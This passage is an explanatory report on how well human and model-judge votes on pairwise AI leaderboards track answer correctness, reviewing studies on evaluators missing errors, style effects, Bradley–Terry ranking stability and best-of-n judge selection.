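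Some votes may not express a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from opinion research for an answer someone gives to a question they have no view on. One annotator in their data scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that greetings and routine factual answers often give people no basis for a preference. The same could easily be true of two correct answers to a simple sum.

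Their evidence that this happens is stronger than their evidence about how often. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the 57% share does not apply to ratings in general. In the larger set of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, about 20% of the scores differed by that much. The classification also depended on whether the content seemed to offer a basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they classed all the inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes.

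Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. One correct answer can be clearly better than another. If an answer works through the two discounts in order before giving $54, a student can solve the next problem alone, while a bare "$54" may teach the student nothing. Voters, unlike the researchers, also do not know in advance that both answers are right. Visible working gives them something to check, so choosing the answer that shows it can be sensible when they are unsure.

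The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Jung and colleagues describe its answers as concise, clearly structured and supported by derivations. It was fourth in accuracy, so good explanations may have helped an already accurate model rank above three that made fewer errors.

A vote still does not show whether an explanation helped. Researchers would have to test whether readers of the winning answers understood more or could solve a similar problem afterwards. A good explanation is also useful only if someone reads it. A tutoring company might reasonably choose the model in first place for its explanations, but a company whose software extracts only the final number would do better with one of the three more accurate models.

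## Why evaluators miss errors

To check the jacket problem, a voter has to work out 75% of $80 and then 90% of the result. Seeing that the $52 answer has tidy steps and a bold total takes no work. Voters can decide by checking the math or by judging the presentation, and Arena records only which button they pressed.

Factual claims take much longer to check than a discount. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) used three annotators to verify claims from language models' answers, which cost about $7.50 per claim even though the annotators were given candidate evidence. An Arena visitor has to find the evidence alone, often for several claims in each answer, and gains little by doing so.

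### Checking and appearance

A simple model illustrates how the two ways of voting combine. Suppose a voter looking at a discriminative pair checks the answers with probability c, and a check always reveals the correct one. Otherwise the voter goes by appearance, which points to the correct answer with probability q. The correct answer then wins with probability

P = c + (1 − c)q

The 74% from the mathematics audit by Jung and colleagues fits the earlier case in which voters who don't check guess, with c = 0.48 and q = 0.5. It fits equally well if fewer voters check but correct answers tend to look better, which is plausible because a wrong answer may also be muddled or contradict itself. The last column of the table gives the correct answer's share of votes if models learned to write more convincing wrong answers and q dropped to 0.4.

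| Appearance favours the correct answer (q) | Voters who check (c) | Votes for the correct answer now | Votes for it if q fell to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 74% | 69% |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 74% | 55% |
| 0.74 | 0 | 74% | 40% |

The vote rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, although a polished wrong answer could win much more easily in some than in others. To distinguish them, researchers have to vary how answers look or observe what people do before they choose.

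### Confident wording and long explanations

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked which errors lower people's overall ratings. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, marked each text for ten types of error. A separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the rating.

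Refusing a reasonable request lowered evaluators' ratings the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article, lowered them much less. Four of the ten error types had no estimated effect, but these were the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of the texts.

Factual errors may have a low weight because the raters didn't notice them, or because they noticed and didn't much mind. The low weight could also come from mistakes in the error marks, because crowdworkers made those too. The second experiment suggests that crowdworkers missed most factual errors.

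In that experiment, hidden instructions made the models write cautiously or assertively, in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 answers themselves. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the comparison.

| Style of the answers | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
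|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in more than half as many cautious answers as the researchers did, but in only about a tenth as many assertive answers. They flagged assertive answers least often, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in them as in the cautious answers. Complex wording had little effect on how often crowdworkers marked errors.

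The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they appear to come from only 48 to 60 answers per style. There were 6 errors among the cautious answers and 14 among the assertive ones, so chance could explain much of that difference. The researchers could also see how assertive each answer was, and they acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the overall gap between 4.3% and 20.3%.

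The crowdworkers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Few people could verify a product description or a set of instructions in that time.

Some of the marks also seem to reflect a general impression of the answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide whether an answer is good and then judge its details accordingly, which would mean that appearance affects even people whose job is to check for errors.

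Answers that people perceived as more assertive also got higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that the tone raised the ratings, because people may also hear confidence in an answer they already think is good. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, likewise found people relatively insensitive to errors and averse to answers in which a model admitted its limits. When the correct answer includes an honest caveat and the wrong one doesn't, q could be well below 0.5.

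Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions themselves, so they had to rely on the explanation. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the longer answers were no more accurate.

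The overestimate depends partly on the questions used. Steyvers and colleagues chose many on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect a higher share. The effect of length is stronger evidence, because the researchers varied length themselves. However, participants judged one answer at a time, and a person comparing two answers might notice that they disagree and look more closely.

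### Programmers who could run the code

Programmers can test an answer instead of trusting how it reads. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare human answers with answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to the same Stack Overflow questions. The researchers had already found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to a larger sample of 517 questions.

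The participants had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. They could run code, search the web and read documentation, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question. They completed about five questions on average, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers. All of them tested code from at least one answer, yet they failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time.

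The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the pairs, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% is less striking than it sounds because 63% of all the ChatGPT answers in the set were wrong. If that share was the same in the pairs they judged, and the human answers were all correct, the wrong answer won about 43% of the pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. In the Arena audit, it won at most 26% of such pairs. The 43% is a rough estimate because there were only 56 pairs and participants ran out of time before the end.

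Ten of the 12 programmers named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, and on average they rated the human answers as more correct. They therefore seem more likely to have overlooked the errors than to have seen and disregarded them. When the researchers pointed out the mistakes afterwards, seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise.

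The type of error also made checking harder. In the larger sample, 48% of ChatGPT's faulty code had wrong logic and 39% misused a function or library, while 2% had wrong syntax. A program with a syntax error usually fails as soon as someone runs it, but one with faulty logic can run and return a plausible result. For example, the earlier function that sorts a list and takes the second entry correctly returns 4 for the list 5, 4, 3, so a voter who tried only that list would conclude that the function works.

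Checks can therefore fail, which the simple model does not allow for. If voters go by appearance when a check fails, c is the share of voters who check successfully. A c of 0.48 could then mean that 48% of voters check and always succeed, or that 80% check and succeed 60% of the time. Encouraging more people to check would help in the first case, but in the second, most voters already check and need better ways of doing it.

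### What readers skip and reread

Reading behaviour shows more directly how much people examine. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the on-screen text so that readers had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, while software recorded where they moved the mouse and how long they kept it there.

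People often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped few words at the start of an answer and more towards the end, particularly in the answer they rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words in the rejected answer and 16 in the chosen one. Readers are therefore more likely to miss a mistake in the last lines of a solution, and they may reject a correct answer with a clumsy opening before they reach its result. Mathematics could be an exception, because a voter may jump straight to the final number.

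Readers reread something in 54% of cases. They reread the answer they eventually chose 38% of the time and the one they rejected 25%. Of those who reread anything, 74% read their chosen answer last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final confirmation. Rereading the preferred answer can expose a mistake in it, but can't show that the other answer was correct.

Readers don't always reject a strange statement after looking at it closely. In one example, a reader compared two answers to a request for interesting beef patty flavourings. The reader lingered over one answer's remark that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, then chose that answer over one that suggested teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix.

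For *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people with at least a master's degree as they compared answers. Their eyes passed over about half the words without stopping. People skip many short and predictable words in ordinary reading too, so this doesn't mean the participants ignored half the content.

Readers spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers. This does not necessarily contradict the mouse study, since people can puzzle over an awkward passage and then skip the rest. The two studies also define rejection differently. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the preferences already recorded in the dataset, so the person being tracked had not necessarily turned down the "rejected" answer.

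Neither study recorded which answers were correct, so neither can provide a value for c. Using a mouse to uncover text is also slower than normal reading and may encourage skipping. Still, the recordings show that people often choose between answers without reading them in full, even when they are paid to compare them.

### What helps people find errors

Evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps evaluators catch errors. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between programmers' familiarity with a topic and how often they overlooked wrong answers, but participants rated their own familiarity, and the study was probably too small to detect a moderate effect. In the experiment on assertiveness, the researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did, but they presumably also had more time and a stronger reason to be careful. Most of the texts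 were everyday ones, such as recipes and product descriptions, so care may have mattered more than specialist knowledge.

The effect of time is hard to judge when people choose their own pace. In the mouse-tracking study, pairs of annotators who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than pairs who agreed (315). They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. The extra time probably didn't cause the disagreement, since close comparisons both take longer and produce more disagreement. Extra time also helps only if people use it to check the answer, and rereading a persuasive explanation may just make it more familiar.

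Running code helps evaluators find faults that show up on the first run, but it helps less with faults that depend on particular inputs. Ten of the 12 programmers had read answers looking for flaws in the reasoning, seven had looked up unfamiliar terms, and four had compared the two answers to see which made more sense. With tests written in advance, they would not have had to think up the inputs that make a program fail.

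People seem to give errors more weight when asked to look for them. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, some crowdworkers marked errors before giving an overall score. Their scores were more closely related to nearly every type of error than the scores of people who had not seen a list of error types. First impressions may again explain part of this, because someone who dislikes an answer can both give it a lower score and find more faults in it.

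Pointing to a suspected error helps more clearly. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked summaries that earlier annotators had compared with the original texts. A language model suggested further errors, and people decided which suggestions were right. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had judged consistent, and the total number of known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. The earlier annotators had all the evidence they needed in the source texts but missed these errors. Some suggestions remained undecided even after a second look, and the count still leaves out any errors that the language model also missed.

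Having the relevant evidence also makes judgments more consistent. In the fact-checking project that spent $7.50 per claim, two more annotators judged 50 of the claims using the passage behind each original verdict. All three verdicts agreed on 94% of these claims. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in finding the right passage, though people who share a misleading passage can also agree on the wrong verdict. Voters who have a reference answer don't need to search. If they know that the jacket costs $54, they can reject $52 immediately, however good the explanation looks.

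Errors can also be easier to recognize when answers that are likely to be wrong are worded with less certainty. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People then became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the simple model, this wording raises q without any extra checking. But if voters dislike expressions of uncertainty, as Li and colleagues found, a model may lose votes when its answer is correct but worded with uncertainty.

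### Rarer and less visible errors

Most of this evidence comes from older models. The answers that fooled crowdworkers and programmers came from 2023 models, and the newest model in the experiments on confidence was a version of GPT-4o. The mouse-tracking study was published in 2025 but used chatbot answers collected by 2022. These experiments can show how confidence, length and incomplete reading mislead people, but their error rates don't apply to the models people compare on Arena in late 2026.

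As errors become rarer, evaluators find fewer of them for the same effort. Suppose it takes four minutes to check one answer thoroughly. If 52% of answers contain an error, as in the ChatGPT sample, a checker who never misses one finds an error about every eight minutes, compared with every 80 minutes if 5% do. A voter who has checked a dozen answers and found no errors may reasonably stop checking, and will then miss the next error however obvious it is.

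The remaining errors may also be harder to recognize. A weak model might misread the question or contradict itself, while a stronger one is more likely to get one step wrong in a long, otherwise sound solution.

Current models could also make checking easier, for instance by linking to sources or by running the code they write and showing the output. None of these experiments tested whether voters open the links or look at the output.

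## When flawed votes still rank models correctly

Voters who often miss errors can still rank models correctly by accuracy. When a leaderboard pools thousands of votes, mistakes that help every model about equally tend to cancel out, but mistakes that mostly help one model can distort the ranking however many people vote.

### Adding up the votes

Suppose models A and B answer the same deterministic tasks with accuracies a and b. Let x be the share of tasks that only A gets right and y the share that only B gets right. Tasks that both get right add the same amount to each accuracy, so x − y = a − b.

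Let r be the chance that the correct answer wins a discriminative pair, and t the share of pairs that are non-discriminative. On those pairs A wins a share of 1/2 + d, so d is positive if voters prefer A's answers when correctness cannot separate the two. A tie counts as half a win for each model. A's win rate is then

r·x + (1 − r)·y + t·(1/2 + d)

Because x + y + t = 1, this simplifies to

A's win rate = 1/2 + (r − 1/2)(a − b) + t·d

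If d is zero and r is above 1/2, the more accurate model wins more than half of the votes. With enough votes, the ranking would still be correct even if voters picked the correct answer in only 51% of discriminative pairs. The formula holds whether or not the two models tend to fail on the same tasks.

The mathematics audit by Jung and colleagues gives rough values of r = 0.74 and t = 0.77 for Arena's voters. With those values, a 5-point lead in accuracy adds only 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 points to the win rate. The last column of the table shows how many of the non-discriminative pairs the less accurate model must win to cancel the lead.

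| Lead in accuracy | Added win rate | Elo points | Rival's share that cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.2 points | 8 | 51.6% |
| 10 points | 2.4 points | 17 | 53.1% |
| 20 points | 4.8 points | 33 | 56.2% |

A slight advantage in style is therefore enough to hide a 5-point lead in accuracy, but hiding a 20-point lead takes a preference for one model's style so strong that most users of the two models would probably notice it.

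The true r may be somewhat higher, because the audit seems to have counted ties as failures. If 15% of the votes on discriminative pairs were ties, counting each as half a win raises r to 0.815. A 5-point lead then adds 1.6 points, and the rival must win 52.0% of the non-discriminative pairs to cancel it.

Large gaps in accuracy are also safer because they limit the share of non-discriminative pairs. If A is 40 points more accurate than B, the two must differ in correctness on at least 40% of the tasks, so t can be no more than 0.6. B would then have to win at least 66% of the non-discriminative pairs to tie with A.

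### What more votes can and cannot fix

Small effects take many votes to detect. The standard error of a win rate based on n votes is about 0.5/√n, so it takes about 6,700 votes between two models to distinguish a win rate 1.2 points above 50% from chance at the usual 95% level. Someone with an answer key could establish the same 5-point lead in accuracy with about 350 tasks.

Ties can also delay a stable ranking. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, ranked older language-processing programs by comparing their outputs with known labels, so human preferences played no part. When they reduced the outputs to yes or no on a collection of toxic comments, 88% of the comparisons were ties. They found that the Bradley–Terry model needs many more comparisons to produce a stable ranking when ties are this common.

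Collecting more votes does not change d. If A is 5 points more accurate than B but B wins 55% of the non-discriminative pairs, A's expected win rate is 47.4%, and additional votes make the wrong ranking look more certain.

The formula also assumes that voters catch both models' errors equally often. If B's wrong answers are more convincing than A's, A wins fewer votes on the pairs where only A is right. With t = 0.77, A's 5-point lead disappears if voters catch about 79% of A's errors but only 69% of B's, even if they have no preference between the models on the other pairs.

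*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for judges that mark one answer at a time as right or wrong. If a judge accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of incorrect ones, a model with accuracy *a* has a pass rate of *f* + (*s* − *f*)*a*. The pass rate rises with accuracy as long as *s* is greater than *f*, so with enough data even a poor judge ranks the models correctly.

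For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Models with accuracies of 90% and 85% would then pass 87% and 85.5% of the time. These rates differ from the models' accuracies, the second only slightly, yet still rank the models correctly. But if the judge accepts 75% of the weaker model's wrong answers, that model passes 87.75% of the time and ranks first.

The proof therefore depends on the judge having the same error rates for every model. Vossler and colleagues also showed that the guarantee fails with three or more grades, such as right, partly right and wrong, even if those error rates are the same for every model. They tested how much this matters in practice by varying their assumptions about judge quality and recalculating the rankings. The order of models stayed mostly the same on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but not on Omni-MATH,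 a set of difficult mathematics problems.

The effect of mistaken votes also depends on which models they favor. In the Bradley–Terry model, two evenly matched models are about equally likely to win a vote, so a mistaken vote between them barely affects the scores. A mistaken win for a very weak model over a very strong one is much less likely, so it pulls the scores further from where they should be.

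*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of comparisons but differed in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings got worse as more of the errors fell on pairs far apart in quality. In tests with real language models judging school texts and student essays, a judge's consistency on far-apart pairs correlated at 0.90 with the quality of its ranking, compared with 0.25 for consistency on close pairs. These correlations come from only 12 combinations of judge and text collection.

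Votes that agree with correctness 74% of the time could therefore produce a good ranking or a bad one. The mathematics audit does not report whether voters made more mistakes when comparing evenly matched models or when comparing strong models with weak ones. Brocai and Becker expect the distinction to matter less on mathematics and code if the models differ widely in skill, because few comparisons are then close.

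### Rankings checked against known answers

In *Correct Looks Better*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether paired comparisons rank models in the same order as accuracy does. They ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, once by accuracy and once by paired comparisons. For the second ranking, a language model compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one, and the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to its choices.

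They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers, in a style that could affect the judge's choice. They told the judge that the answers might or might not be correct, and asked it to choose the one it was more confident was correct. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Material | Models | Comparisons (rounded) | Model pairs out of order |
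|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions from many subjects | 12 | 30,000 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 10 | 5,000 | 8.9% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 100,000 | 7.4% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 13 | 115,000 | 7.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 10,000 | 20% |

On MMLU-Pro, only 4 of the 66 model pairs were in the wrong order, whereas a random ranking would get half wrong on average. On GSM8K and BBH, the judge reached this accuracy after just 20% to 30% of the possible comparisons.

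SimpleQA was the hardest test because the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. When Remeli and Hardt had the same judge mark each answer as correct or incorrect, 38.2% of the model pairs came out in the wrong order, nearly twice as many as with paired comparisons.

A judge that doesn't know the answer may still recognize which of two answers is less plausible, and under the formula r only needs to be slightly above one half. The judge may also have preferred the more accurate models for other reasons. The SimpleQA experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

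Comparing answers did not always work better than grading them. The table gives Kendall's tau for five judges on SimpleQA. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if half the pairs are out of order, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Paired comparisons | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
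| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

The strong judge, o3, did better when it graded answers directly. Three of the four weak judges did better with paired comparisons, though the difference was small for gpt-oss-120b. With phi-4 as the judge, even the better method produced a ranking close to random.

Gemma was the exception, although it was a very lenient grader. It accepted 91.3% of attempted answers, while even the most accurate models were right only about half the time. But it rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models and only 1.2% to 2.2% from the three most accurate. That difference was enough to rank the models fairly well, much as the proof by Vossler and colleagues would allow, even though the grades were useless as estimates of accuracy.

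Phi-4's direct grades failed because its errors affected some models more than others. When a reply declined to answer, phi-4 marked it incorrect 76.7% of the time. SimpleQA's accuracy measure counts only attempted answers, so these errors lowered the scores of models that declined more often.

### Why pairs without a correct choice still helped

Nearly 58% of the comparisons were non-discriminative, so preferences about style could have greatly distorted the rankings. Remeli and Hardt corrected for length, headers, bold text and lists, and for any bias in the judge toward models from its own developer. The corrections changed the rankings only slightly and improved them modestly on some benchmarks.

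They then ranked the models without the discriminative pairs, using only answer pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. Average tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68, so about 16% of model pairs were out of order instead of 10%. If the judge's preferences on these answer pairs had been unrelated to the models' accuracy, about half of the model pairs would have been out of order. In the formula, d usually had the same sign as a − b, which means the more accurate model also tended to win on these answer pairs.

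When the researchers kept only discriminative pairs, the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH. Results did not improve on SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond, perhaps because too few comparisons remained.

The other pairs helped partly because of a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then fails to stop. It may repeat the last sentence many times or invent new questions and answer them. They found echo in 65% of the BBH answers, ranging from none for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Judges disliked echo, and less accurate models did it more.

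To test whether echo itself changed the judge's choices, the researchers took 500 pairs in which neither answer had echo and added three copies of the question and answer to the end of one answer. The judge, o3, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A had the added copies and rose to 81% when B had them.

In 108 discriminative pairs, where one answer was correct, adding repetition to A rather than B made a difference of only 7 points, compared with 52 points in the main experiment. The 95% interval runs from a 21-point effect against the repetitive answer to a 6-point effect in its favor. Repetition clearly mattered much less in these pairs, but with so few of them, it could still have had a moderate effect.

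Echo explains why judging by appearance did little harm here and why the result may not carry over to stronger models. A very small model that cannot stop writing loses on both appearance and accuracy. Two leading models that both finish their answers properly are more likely to differ in length, tone or layout, and the more accurate one may not have the more popular style.

### From model judges to human voters

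The judges in these experiments were language models asked which answer was more likely to be correct, whereas Arena asks people which answer best fits their needs. A judge told to look for correctness should have a higher r than a voter who may reward a friendly explanation. A language model also processes every answer in full, while the mouse-tracking study showed that people often don't read to the end.

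Evidence is mixed on whether model judges and people rank models the same way. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 Arena contests between nine models, for which they also had the human votes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual voters, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, but each ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of models differently from the human ranking. Their errors, measured against human preference instead of accuracy, mostly cancelled out. GPT-6 Luna's kappa was 0.05, and it ordered 15 of the 36 pairs differently.

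Collecting more judgments did not make up for GPT-6 Luna's poor alignment. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference and repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 judgments for each pair. GPT-6 Luna failed to reliably pick the model humans preferred in 16 of the 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 judgments to pick it reliably in 22 pairs.

These contests covered all kinds of requests, so the human ranking does not order models by accuracy, and a judge that disagrees with it may be better at assessing facts. The two larger Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, matched the human ranking less closely than Haiku did. The study still shows that success with one judge does not guarantee success with another, let alone with the public.

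The nearest human equivalent to Remeli and Hardt's test is the Arena mathematics audit, where correctness and preference had a correlation of 0.71. If this figure compares the models' accuracy with their win rates, voters ranked models less accurately than gpt-oss-20b did on most of the benchmarks, where the comparable correlation was above 0.9. But the audit averaged only about 80 answers per model, so chance alone would have lowered the correlation considerably.

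The range of models matters too. Remeli and Hardt started from a list that ran from the tiny Gemma 3 1B to Claude Opus 4, and the models' accuracies on SimpleQA ranged from about 4% to 54%. Gaps that large are hard for style to outweigh. But buyers who consult a leaderboard more often choose among a few strong models with similar accuracy.

They also dropped models until no two were within 1 point of each other in accuracy, which removed the hardest comparisons. When they ranked the models on GSM8K again without that filter, using 41 models instead of 27, tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, so the high agreement does not depend on the filter. Even so, most of the 820 pairs among 41 models are not close in accuracy, and a method could get nearly all of them right while ordering the top five badly.

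Kendall's measure would not reveal such a failure because it counts every misplaced pair equally. As the paper points out, moving the best of ten models to sixth place counts the same as swapping five pairs of neighbors throughout the list. The researchers also did not test models optimized to win comparisons.

Levtsov and Ustalov found that paired comparisons, which give only relative scores, can also overlook rare but serious faults. They attached long random strings to 5% of the outputs of some programs. This pushed those programs towards the bottom on two measures of distance from the correct text but left the Bradley–Terry ranking largely unchanged. In a paired comparison, a losing answer counts as one loss whether it contains a small slip or complete nonsense.

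### How the mix of requests moves a model

An overall leaderboard combines different kinds of requests, and models have different strengths across them. Jung and colleagues compared how models ranked in each of 53 request categories with how they ranked overall. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), web page design and programming (0.70), and simple queries and quick facts (0.76).

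None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. When the researchers asked a language model to explain those wins, it consistently cited correct and precise handling of structured data. These explanations are guesses about the voters' reasons, but they fit data processing, where a misplaced number can make an answer wrong.

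Minimax-m1 ranked 19th in votes overall and first in votes on mathematics, where it was fourth in accuracy. As a guide to mathematical ability, the overall ranking placed it 15 positions too low, while the mathematics votes placed it only 3 positions too high. For this model, relying on votes about other kinds of request caused a larger error than voters' mistakes about mathematics.

Success in a small category barely affects the overall score. Suppose 6% of a model's votes are on mathematics, and the model wins 82% of those and 50% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 51.9%, which puts it about 13 Elo points above an average opponent.

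Minimax-m1 won 82% of its decided mathematics votes, and 95% of those on algebra-solving questions. Even if a third of its mathematics contests were discriminative and it won them all, it would have needed to win about 73% of the others, where both answers were right or both wrong. Its first place therefore probably reflects a large positive d as well as high accuracy.

### Close races at the top

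The top positions on a leaderboard get the most attention, and they often depend on very small differences in score. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores to confirm the change.

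Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to an earlier version, GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, the earlier version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

These are worst cases. Two votes removed at random would almost never have this effect, and a swap in rank between two versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores matters little to most users. Basketball rankings are fragile in the same way, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The result mainly shows that first and second place can be practically tied even with tens of thousands of votes.

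The ranking based on prepared questions was harder to change. On MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions judged by experts, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) to change which model ranked first. They suggest that better questions and more expert judges explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the first-place model harder to displace.

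Arena now has far more votes, but more votes do not make the models less similar. If all the votes between the top two models of November 2026 were on mathematics like that in the audit, a lead of about 4 points in accuracy would produce the 7 Elo points between them. The same gap would appear if the two models were equally accurate and the higher-ranked one won 51.3% of the votes on non-discriminative pairs, and there is no way to tell these cases apart from the scores alone.

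### Choosing a model and choosing an answer

Voting errors that cancel out across thousands of questions still matter to someone who needs the right answer to one. With r = 0.74, a person shown one right and one wrong answer fails to choose the right one about a quarter of the time, however well the pooled votes rank the models. Trusting the leaderboard instead doesn't solve the problem, because even the better model is often wrong when the two disagree. In the earlier example of models with accuracies of 90% and 85%, the better model is right in only 61% of discriminative pairs.

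Many AI systems generate several answers to one request, have a judge score them, and return the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this method on 5,000 Arena requests with four candidate answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the study compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

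The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Differences between requests accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores, so a judge can get a good overall correlation by giving low scores to all the answers on hard requests and high scores to all the answers on easy ones. Doing so does not help it choose among four answers to one request.

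Landesberg measured the practical value of the judge as its recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves:

recovery = (judge's result − random result) / (best possible result − random result)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 had become no better at telling similar answers apart. A wide range of quality can make a judge of answers look better than it is, just as it can with a ranking of models.

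The reference scores in that test were an imperfect measure of quality. A second test used 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 answers already marked right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 among answers to the same problem, and recovery was 30%. For example, if a random choice were right 50% of the time and a perfect selector 90%, a judge with 30% recovery would be right 62% of the time.

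Some of the loss came from the scoring method. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same request often received the same score. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 directly which was better raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when four candidates were compared in every possible pairing, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. For GPT-4.1-mini, recovery was 12.3% with direct comparison and 26.2% with separate scores. For GPT-5, it was 68.6% and 79.8%, in a trial with just 40 requests.

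The choice of judge matters at least as much as the format. On a shared sample of 500 Arena requests, recovery from separate scores ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. A developer who wants to use a judge to select answers therefore has to measure how often it finds the right one among candidates of similar quality, because this can't be inferred from how well it ranks models.

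## What happens when models are built to win votes

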